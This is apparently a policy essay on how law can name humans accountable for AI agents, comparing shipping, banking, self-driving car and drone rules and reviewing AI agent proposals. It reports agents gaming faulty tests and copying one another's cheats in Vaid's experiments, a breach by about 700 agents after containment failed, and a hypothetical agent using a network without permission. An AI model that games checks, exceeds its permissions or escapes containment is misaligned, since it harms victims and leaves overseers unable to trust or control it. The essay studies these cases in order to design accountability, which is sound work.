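The regime has no separate role for AI, so the manager in charge of an activity also answers for any agent that carries it out. Simmons & Simmons reported early in 2026 that the FCA was focusing on how senior managers can meet their responsibilities when firms use AI. Suppose a bank's agent, assigned to close dormant accounts, closes 4,000 active ones. The statement of responsibilities would identify the manager within minutes. The argument would then be about whether that manager had asked for tests, a daily limit on closures and an alert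 for unusually high numbers, none of which requires the manager to understand how the model works.

### The person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for how a self-driving car drives from an individual to a company. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", does not commit an offence because of the way it drives. The responsible company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is usually the manufacturer or software developer. To get authorisation, it has to show that it is of good repute, has enough money and can keep the car driving safely and legally.

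When a car runs a red light, the Act lets the authorities fine the company, order it to correct the software, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, without convicting it of careless driving. For most failures they need to show how the car drove, not what anyone at the company knew or intended. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that applies the Act to AI agents, describes the company as directly liable for driving offences, which makes the Act sound more like criminal law than it is.

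The company must also nominate an individual responsible for the information it gives the authorities. This person can face prosecution if the company withholds safety information or provides false safety information, but not merely because a car hits someone. The job is much narrower than a ship's master's or a senior banker's. That seems fair, since one person can check whether a safety report is honest but cannot supervise every journey.

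An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers payment. The insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The person in the seat keeps a few duties, including taking over when the car signals the need with enough warning. Together, the two Acts clearly divide responsibility for control, information and payment.

The 2024 Act has no enforcement record yet. The government has been aiming to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027, so no company has held an authorisation that it could lose.

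Interface would extend the idea to AI agents by sorting them into five levels of autonomy. At the two lowest levels, the user closely supervises a narrow task and keeps most of the liability. At levels three and four, responsibility starts to move to developers and integrators. They bear most of it at level five, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

Linking responsibility to control makes sense, but levels work better for cars than for AI agents. A government authorises a particular car to drive itself in particular conditions, and its owner can't give it new powers. A deployer can make a cautious agent dangerous by changing a few permissions, without the developer knowing. Ash would probably have been at a high level because its research team left its access unrestricted. Interface's scheme would then shift responsibility towards the developers of the model and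 framework, in a case where the team's own choices mattered most.

### Drones that fly out of sight

The United States is planning a similar change for drones. Commercial drone flights there usually need a certified remote pilot, who has to keep the drone in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. AirData, which sells software to drone operators, says the main change is to move responsibility for compliance from individual pilots to the operating organisation.

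The organisation would still have to fill two roles. The operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety and security of all its flights. The flight coordinator would monitor live flights and intervene when needed, and could oversee several drones at once. According to *New FAA Regulations*, a guide from the training company Drone U, the supervisor would qualify through training or experience and would not need an FAA certificate.

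Because the supervisor would not need a certificate, the FAA would have none to suspend. Mr Justice Sheen had the same problem with the Herald's directors. The FAA would have to act mainly against the organisation's permission to fly, which is a stronger sanction but a poorly targeted one when only one supervisor is at fault.

Dividing authority this way could also cause trouble in an emergency. The supervisor would have final authority but, unlike a ship's master, would not be close to the danger. The supervisor may be responsible for dozens of flights, while the coordinator is the one who sees a helicopter approaching. The final rule should let the coordinator act first and explain to the supervisor afterwards.

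The most disputed proposal affects pilots outside the drone company. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, with exceptions such as aircraft landing at or leaving an airport. A pilot in an old light aircraft might find it very hard to give way to a small drone they cannot see. The FAA reopened public comments on the issue in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions.

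The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost a year late. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and that its contents were not public. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. Nobody has yet enforced the rule, and either role could still change.

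### Why banking and transport moved in opposite directions

A driving test or pilot's exam checks whether a person can handle a vehicle. Once software drives or flies it, the person's skill matters much less for safety. The company chose the software, receives data from every vehicle, and can fix a fault in all of them at once. Licensing the company also lets the authorities quickly stop a whole fleet. It would be odd to keep punishing the person in the seat for what the company's software did.

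Before 2008, regulators licensed banks and could fine them, but shareholders bore the fines, and taxpayers bore the cost of rescuing the banks that failed. Executives could say that a committee had taken the decision or that nobody had told them about the risk. After HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, nearly collapsed, the regulator at the time fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who paid £500,000. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers sheltered behind an "accountability firewall". Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime to try to hold them personally accountable.

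The two changes are less opposed than they look, because both gave responsibility to someone who could change how the activity was run. Transport law moved it from the driver to the company, and banking law moved it from the bank as a whole to its most senior people, not its traders. The Automated Vehicles Act also provides for a named individual inside the company, and regulators still fine banks as well as bankers.

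For AI agents, this suggests starting with the firm and then naming a senior person within it. The employee who typed the instruction would seldom be the right choice. But the banking model depends on regulators who approve each senior manager and supervise the firm continuously. Such oversight could work for the largest developers, or for agents that control dangerous equipment. It would be excessive for a bakery that uses an agent to answer its email, so a rule for small deployers would have to name the business instead.

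### What exists for AI agents

None of the main rules and proposals for AI agents yet makes a particular human at a company personally answerable for what an agent does:

| Instrument | Who has to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agent framework | The organisation, through teams and roles it chooses | Voluntary guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer, which must assign people to oversee the system | Binding law, but the duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
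| AI AGENT Act | The agent and its provider | Bill before a US Senate committee |
| White House accord | AI companies, through safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary commitments |

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. One of the framework's four parts is about making humans "meaningfully accountable". IMDA says the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests that leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, cybersecurity teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the company's policies and report problems.

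This is sensible management advice, but four groups with overlapping duties can reproduce the problem of many hands inside one company. The accountancy firm PwC, an example IMDA added in May, partly solves this for an application that drafts internal reports. PwC assigns the application a "use case owner", who remains accountable for using it responsibly and ensuring that humans oversee it. Other staff build the system and check each draft. This arrangement comes close to naming a person, although PwC created the role itself and no law attaches consequences to it.

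IMDA also recommends giving each agent a unique identity. In January it wrote that this identity "may need to be" tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and in May it changed this to "should be". The firmer wording is an improvement, but a company could follow it by tying one agent to another, or to a department that later closes. It would be better to require these ties to lead to a current employee.

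IMDA also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. In the mail-server case, this limit would have ruled out Natalie's approval of the reset. IMDA's advice to seek human approval before irreversible actions would not have been enough on its own.

**The EU.** Article 26 of the AI Act is binding and mentions humans more directly. It requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This addresses da Luz's capability gap, since a deployer that assigned an overseer without authority would be in breach. Deployers must also keep the system logs they control for at least six months, which suits AI agents much better than the MASS Code's 30 days.

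However, the deployer carries the duty and would pay any fine. It does not have to give a regulator the overseer's name, and the Act does not penalise the overseer for missing something. A regulator could act before an accident, because it would only need to show that the deployer had failed to assign suitable people or to support them. The Act separately requires many non-European providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

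The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the digital omnibus moved it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that answers a small firm's email would usually not be high-risk, so the firm would not have to assign anyone to watch it even after those dates.

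Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. U.S. Senate records show that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. Warner cited the breach, which about 700 agents carried out, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But the bill covers agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers on large online platforms, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's tests.

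The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* places its main duties on the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. The agent must follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises a similar proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to impose legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Such duties can give a court a standard for judging what the software did, but a person or company must still face the consequences.

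The draft holds the provider accountable. The provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. The Commission can remove a provider from the register or seek penalties, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The draft attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider, but it is less clear whether it does the same for a single disastrous mistake. One clause seems to let the Commission deregister a provider after any violation by its agent.

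A consumer who runs their own agent also counts as a provider, so someone who used free software to do their shopping might have to register with a federal agency, even though no executive at a large AI company would have to give their name. That is an odd result for a consumer protection bill, and the committee should exempt people who run an agent only for themselves.

The draft handles chains of agents better. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's AI without the user's specific permission, and the second agent would owe the same duties. Agents would also have to keep records of their actions. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft does not allocate losses when an agent exceeds its authority. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than the user expected, the draft does not determine who pays.

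**The White House accord.** AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month later, so a company could hire its auditor before there is agreement on what the auditor should check.

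Like the inspector who read the Terry Siete's permits, an auditor can be a useful outsider. A safety team is a weaker version of the designated person unless someone on it can take a warning directly to the chief executive. The January standards could require each company to name the head of its safety team and the executive who must answer that person's warnings. Naming them would cost the companies almost nothing, and auditors would know whom to interview first.

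## Can one person fairly answer for what no one could foresee?

Punishing a named executive is easy to defend if they ignored a warning, but harder if an agent did something nobody had predicted, which Matthias called the responsibility gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) state this worry as a theorem in *The Accountability Horizon*. They argue that in some groups of humans and AI agents, no division of responsibility can meet four modest conditions. If this holds for real companies, naming one person might be unfair however well lawmakers design the role.

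### The four conditions

Tibebu and Shemtaga treat responsibility for an outcome as a whole that the participants divide into shares. They call their conditions axioms:

- Only participants whose actions affected the outcome can have a share (attributability).
- A share can't be larger than the probability that the participant could have given to that type of outcome beforehand, based on what they knew and what they were about to do (the foreseeability bound).
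- At least one participant must have a share above some minimum, so that responsibility does not dissolve into tiny amounts (non-vacuity).
- The shares must add up to 1, with nothing left over (completeness).

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include at least one human and one AI agent. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose notes go back to the diagnostic model. They assume that each agent sometimes does what its human supervisor would have approved and sometimes follows its own policy, using information the supervisor doesn't have. They also assume that the connections stay fixed and that the loop settles into a stable pattern.

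"Autonomy" here is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.9 on both has an autonomy of 0.81. The autonomy of the whole loop is that of its least autonomous agent.

The main step in the proof is a limit on foresight. To predict the outcome, everyone in the loop has to predict an agent whose reasoning they can't fully see, so Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy. No share can then exceed that figure either, so the shares of *n* participants total at most *n* × (1 − autonomy). They cannot reach 1 if the autonomy is above 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold called the "Accountability Horizon".

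Suppose one human works in a loop with two agents, and the autonomy is 0.8, which is above the threshold of about 0.67 for three participants. Each participant can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, so the shares total at most 0.6 and at least 0.4 belongs to nobody. A rule that names the human in advance does not raise that person's limit of 0.2.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They acknowledge that this shows the model is internally consistent, not that it describes real deployments. The figures in their worked examples are also invented. In one example, a trading operation with eight agents has an autonomy of 0.621, just below the threshold, and raising it to 0.70 leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

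### Problems with the proof

The limit on foresight is the weakest step, because a person can be bad at predicting an agent's choices and still good at predicting harm. A casino can't predict the next number on a roulette wheel, but it knows how often zero comes up. Suppose a firm's records show that agents with unrestricted access break something in 30% of weeks. Anyone who has read the records can put the chance of a breakage next week at 30%, even if the agents' reasoning is completely hidden. If the agents' autonomy is 0.8, the theorem would cap that foresight at 20%. An appendix to the paper includes the outcome's ordinary frequency in a similar limit, but the version the theorem relies on leaves it out.

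The foreseeability bound also gives strange results in cases without AI. A drunk driver has much less than a 1% chance of killing someone on any given trip. Taken literally, the bound would limit the driver to less than 1% of the responsibility for a death. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that *kind* of harm, which is a much easier test to meet.

Another problem is that the proof gives no share to people outside the loop, on the grounds that nothing they do changes how the loop's members respond to one another. But an outsider can change what goes into the loop, for example by widening an agent's permissions, so this step works only for a loop that nobody outside can influence. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes a related point about the Hugging Face breach. No human directed each of the roughly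 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed. But OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. A naming rule should reach the people who made those choices.

The threshold also moves in an odd direction as the loop grows:

| Participants in the loop | Threshold | Limit on total shares at autonomy 0.8 | Necessarily unassigned |
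|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | None |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.0, more than enough | None |

Adding two more agents to the three-member loop would make the unassigned responsibility disappear, because each new member adds another allowance of 0.2, whether or not anyone understands the system better. This is the reverse of the problem of many hands, in which more participants make it harder to say who is responsible.

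Most of those allowances can belong to software, because the model lets an AI agent hold a share just as a human can. In the hospital example, the autonomy is 0.175, which Tibebu and Shemtaga place safely below the threshold. But the physician is the only human in the loop and can bear at most 0.825. If software can't be responsible, no one bears the other 0.175. The same is true of any autonomy above zero when only one human is in the loop.

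Tibebu and Shemtaga also exempt one-way chains, in which nothing flows back to the agents, however autonomous they are. This exemption again depends on software holding shares of responsibility. A person who starts a fully autonomous agent and walks away could bear no responsibility, leaving all of it with the agent.

Giving software a share of the responsibility seems to achieve little. DeBardeleben points out that an AI system has no career or professional standing to lose, and that engineers who retrain it after an accident are adjusting a product. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, is more open to the idea and imagines society treating agents first as artefacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. But for now, Burgess assigns ultimate responsibility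 for an agent to its owner.

### Blame, payment and duties

Even a sound version of the theorem would not affect most of the duties in this field, because shipping law and tort law often deliberately drop the first two conditions. A tanker's registered owner can owe compensation for a spill it could not have foreseen, and a bus company can owe it for a manoeuvre it had forbidden and took no part in.

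Tibebu and Shemtaga show that a highly autonomous group can still assign all the responsibility by naming one overseer, but only by giving up attributability and the foreseeability bound. Giving these up is a serious problem if the overseer will be punished, but usually a minor one if the overseer only has to pay compensation, because an order to compensate someone need not imply that the payer did anything wrong.

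Duties to monitor and report don't depend on foreseeing the accident either. A designated person who never opens the incident reports breaches the duty by not reading them, which was within that person's control. Nobody needs to prove that the person could have predicted what the agent would do.

The theorem therefore matters mainly for blame based on personal fault, where the completeness condition is doubtful. When a court divides a £900,000 loss, the shares must add up to £900,000, but guilt doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If two people rob a bank together, each is guilty of the whole robbery, and if lightning burns down a barn, nobody is guilty. Some harm done by AI agents may likewise be nobody's fault, and the law can still make somebody pay for it without assigning blame.

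Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate this reply and regard unassigned responsibility as a failure of governance. They calculate that if a society accepts assigning only a fraction *g* of the responsibility, the threshold becomes 1 − *g*/*n*. In the example with three participants and an autonomy of 0.8, the society could assign at most 60%. They also note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Britain's corporate manslaughter law comes close to this by letting prosecutors add up the failings of several managers.

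The objection holds only for punishment. A law that made a named person guilty whenever an agent did harm would sometimes imprison people for outcomes they could neither foresee nor prevent, which would be unjust.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

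One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light made the valve appear closed because it showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the public discussion blamed them.

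Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then they had to take over during an emergency.

A person in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* presents the crash as an accident without a single culprit, for which the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership or the regulators might be responsible. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Investigators had found that the driver was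 distracted by a phone, but they had also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers. The driver deserved some blame, but probably should not have been the only one convicted.

### Workers who defend an AI system's decisions

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used. The groups differed in who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

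The five finance workers were in the worst position. Automated systems approved or refused loans, and the workers had to explain the results to customers. One said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Another described two friends in very similar situations. Only one of them got a loan, and the worker could only apologize. Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed something important, but they could do little to record the exception or change the result.

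Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". It closely resembles the capability gap of a ship's master who lacks the means to intervene, but these workers had to answer for a decision that someone had already taken away from them.

The study doesn't show that firms punish such workers. Its subjects had to explain and defend decisions, which is uncomfortable but much less serious than a fine or a prison sentence. The sample is small, and almost everyone in the weakest position worked in banking, so the study can't separate the effect of the role from that of the industry. Lee and colleagues also didn't interview the executives who bought the systems.

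A larger field study supports this. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and reported in *Harvard Business Review* in July that workers had to justify AI decisions they had not made. When those workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with, having to explain the AI system's answer tended to become pressure to accept it. If that happens to a named person, the company loses the independent judgement the role was supposed to provide.

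SmarterArticles also describes a framework in the journal *Digital Society* for a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an automated workflow. The argument is conceptual rather than empirical, but it fairly describes how the people involved may feel. Those involved in the Herald disaster could have felt the same, but Sheen still held particular people responsible.

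### The case for naming someone anyway

Firms can also avoid responsibility by naming nobody. Fortune (2026) quotes Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, on "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 respondents agreed and 17% disagreed. The panel was small and selected, so the reasons matter more than the percentages. One panellist, the executive Amit Shah, called the idea of an autonomous decision maker a "governance fiction" that helps firms launder blame.

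The article about the panel recommends both naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys the agent. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, because a company can name someone much more easily than it can organise shared responsibility. That tension is manageable if the named person has a duty to run or monitor the activity and the companies still owe compensation. Naming someone for "every decision" is a bigger problem, because nobody could have considered each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face breach. It makes more sense to name someone for an activity, such as a test or a customer service operation.

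A person is not a scapegoat if they knowingly accept such a role, have real powers and can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable steps. They answer for how they used their own powers rather than for what others did. The six clinicians in Lee and colleagues' study worked under a mild form of this arrangement. They used AI advice but made the final decision and answered for it. They wanted better support, such as a warning when a scan differed from a model's training data.

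The powers have to be usable, though. An HR director in the same study could depart from the AI system's recommendation, but said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Chubb's tanker captain, who was formally free to refuse the dangerous route, was in a similar position. A named person who can suspend an agent will probably do so too late if colleagues treat each suspension as a failure.

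An employee who has to accept the accountable role or leave has not consented very freely. Higher pay helps a little, but a written right to refuse the role until the company provides enough staff and access would help more. After an accident, one alarming log entry looks obvious even if it arrived among a million others, so a court should ask what the person actually saw and whether they had set up a sensible way to find such entries.

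Fairness also depends on who bears the burden of proof. UK law puts it on a ship's designated person but not on a senior banker. The case for putting it on the company that deploys an AI agent does not extend to an individual who faces prison, because the company may have dismissed that person and cut off their access to the logs.

Finally, prosecutors should not have to wait for a disaster. If they charge people only after serious harm, two named persons who were equally careless will fare very differently because one was unlucky. An offence of failing to monitor would treat them alike and base liability more closely on what each could control. But as the Prestige case suggests, this protects the accused only if the court looks at each decision separately.

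### Agents that copy other agents

A named person may supervise an agent carefully and still miss the influence of agents that other people run. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test expected instead of solving the problem.

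Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and could read a shared record of one another's code, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one also cheated. Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, with a cheater planted in each network. Agents could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. About 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

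The experiments' design and results limit how far this generalises. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behaviour also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also ran all the agents in a single experimental system, so applying the results to agents from different companies requires some extrapolation.

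An agent's behavior can change with its setting, which is a problem for anyone who has to certify that it is safe. A named person could test an agent in isolation, see it cheat 7% of the time, and decide that ordinary checks will catch this. They could then connect it to a shared code repository where it cheats almost every time, even though the model and the rule against cheating haven't changed.

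It is still fair to hold the named person to a duty. Ship's masters have to keep a lookout for other ships even though they don't steer them. Now that Vaid has published these results, a reasonable person in the role would test how the agent behaves when it can see other agents' bad work, and would control which shared records it can read. It would be unfair to blame that person for the original cheating by another firm's agent, or for a kind of influence that nobody had yet documented.

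Whoever runs the shared record has duties too, because they control which work is marked as accepted, and the person named for a visiting agent usually does not. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings arrive before then. In the networks, such warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

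## How registration, certificates and detention work across borders

A duty to supervise an AI agent is of little use to a victim in another country if nobody there can find the supervisor or hold them accountable. Ships that travel between countries pose the same problem. Maritime law requires each ship to register in one country, whose certificates other countries accept, and lets ports detain a ship that has no valid certificate.

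### One ship, one flag

Under Article 91 of the Law of the Sea Convention, each country decides which ships it will register, and a registered ship takes that country's nationality. Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time. On the high seas, only the flag state normally has jurisdiction over the ship. If a ship switches between two flags for convenience, it can't claim either nationality, and other countries can treat it as having none.

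Article 94 requires a flag state to keep a register, apply its own law to each ship and its master, officers and crew, and hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas. A country that believes a flag state is neglecting a ship can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate. Article 94 provides no further remedy, so a negligent flag state largely judges its own conduct.

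A register also needs a reliable way to identify each ship. Large ships have an IMO number that stays with the hull for life, even if the owners rename the ship, change its flag and replace much of its steel.

### Certificates that other countries accept

Inspectors cannot repeat a full safety audit at every port, so countries rely on one another's certificates. Regulation 20 of the UK Government's January 2026 draft ISM regulations lets the UK ask another country that has joined SOLAS to audit a British ship or the company that runs it. That country can then issue a certificate with the same effect as a British one, and the UK can ask it to cancel the certificate if serious problems emerge. Regulation 21 lets the UK do the same work for other countries.

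Sharing audits saves effort when a company's ships fly several flags. According to *MGN 708(M) Guidance on the merchant shipping international safety management regulations*, such a company should agree a single audit plan with all the flag states, although each state still issues its own Document of Compliance. The UK may leave the company's audit to another flag state if only a small part of the fleet is British, but not if the fleet includes a passenger ship. Under regulation 22, a company that disputes the result of a British audit has 21 days to ask for an independent arbitrator, such as a naval architect or a qualified ship's master.

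Under Regulation 23, a company must not operate a foreign ship in UK waters without a valid Document of Compliance for that type of ship, and the ship must not leave a UK port without a valid Safety Management Certificate. A ship from a country outside SOLAS needs documents that show an equivalent standard, so an owner cannot avoid the rule by choosing a flag outside the treaty. Sending an unsafe ship away, rather than keeping it in the country, would only move the danger elsewhere.

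Suppose an inspector in Southampton finds that a Panamanian cargo ship's safety certificate has expired. Regulation 27 lets the inspector detain the ship, because there are "clear grounds" for believing it is in breach. The inspector must give the master a notice stating the reasons, and the UK must immediately inform Panama in writing. Once the company has a valid certificate, it can ask for the ship back. The UK must release it if nobody starts a prosecution within seven days of the detention, or earlier if the company provides £30,000 as security. The company can also challenge the notice before an arbitrator and seek compensation if the detention was invalid.

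Without the security, a foreign company could ignore a British fine once its ship had left. A ship's owners have a strong reason to cooperate while it is stuck in port, earning nothing.

### Open registers and port State control

The main weakness of this system is that owners can choose the flag. An open register accepts ships whose owners have little other connection with the country, and charges them fees. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999) that other countries cannot use this requirement to challenge a registration. A register that enforces the rules strictly may therefore lose business to a more lenient one.

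In 1982, fourteen European countries responded by agreeing to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, now has 27 members. Paris MoU (2026) describes port State control as a way to enforce the rules when the owner and the flag state have failed to do so. The Tokyo Memorandum does similar work for 22 authorities around the Pacific. IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* and Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* give the totals for last year:

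| 2025 | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Inspections that found deficiencies | 9,879 | 23,230 |
| Detentions | 688 | 1,255 |
| Detention rate | 4.18% | 3.53% |
| Detention rate in 2024 | 4.03% | 3.71% |

Inspectors look for risky ships, so these rates do not describe the average ship. High-risk ships accounted for 41% of the Tokyo inspections. The share of ships inspected is probably a better sign of how well the system works. Inspectors boarded about 66% of the individual ships that visited the Tokyo region in 2025, so an owner who regularly sends a bad ship there is likely to have it inspected.

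The agreements also put pressure on flag states by publishing their records. The Paris "White, Grey and Black" list grades every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years, according to how often inspectors detained its ships. This grade affects the risk rating of each ship flying that flag. Paris also grades classification societies and the other organisations that act for flag states. In the worst cases, its members can ban a ship from their ports, and they imposed 19 bans in 2025.

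Open registers do not necessarily have high detention rates. The Tokyo MOU lists 30 flags whose ships had an above-average detention rate in 2025. Panama is on the list, but Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which also run very large open registers, are not. The list also includes the UK, France and the Netherlands. A flag needed only 20 inspections to qualify, so a single detention could change some of these rates a lot.

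Detention does not always solve the problem. In 2025 the Tokyo authorities identified 52 ships that inspectors had detained at least three times within twelve months. They also reported a growing number of ships with fraudulent flags or certificates. They planned to start publishing lists of the best and worst companies in January 2026. The lists should make it harder for an owner to escape a bad record by buying another ship.

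### What could a register of agents list?

A similar register for AI agents would need something that stays the same long enough to register. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. Someone asks Claude to speed up their home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

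Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification connects an agent's action to the human or company behind it. "Thick" identification separates the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a court can aim a penalty at the right one. They give six reasons why this is hard:

- An agent can start a swarm of copies, which might count as one agent or many.
- Agents that run on different companies' models can work together as a single unit.
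- People can gradually replace an agent's model, instructions and memory, like the planks in the Ship of Theseus.
- Some agents exist for years and others only for the length of one task.
- A copy may include an agent's memory or only its model, and after copying it may be unclear which version is the original.
- Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its model, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

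Shipping numbers each hull, which avoids the question of whether a ship is still the same ship after its parts are replaced. Arbel and colleagues avoid a similar question about AI agents by proposing a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and any change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

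An A-corp would act through a secret digital key. The agent in charge would hold the main key and give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A bank could check an agent's digital signature against a public register in a fraction of a second, as a browser checks that a website is genuine. The bank would not need to know how many agents were involved. After an accident, investigators could trace the permission back to the main key and then to the owners.

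Any act under one of these permissions would count as the A-corp's own, so its owners could not argue that a subagent had exceeded its instructions. This would settle in advance some questions that courts ask about borrowed workers, and would leave a record of each handover in a chain of agents.

The thick half of the proposal is more speculative. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect the agent that holds the main key to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. An A-corp that chose these agents badly would waste its assets and eventually fail, so the better-run ones would remain. But Vaid's experiments suggest that an agent that trusts an exact copy of itself could be wrong about how the copy will behave in a different setting.

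Market selection also does not help people whom a badly run A-corp harms before it fails. Arbel and colleagues would limit the owners' liability by default, though courts could hold owners liable if they underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud. Shipping's one-ship companies show the danger of relying on that exception. Compulsory insurance would protect victims better than a lawsuit over whether the company had enough capital.

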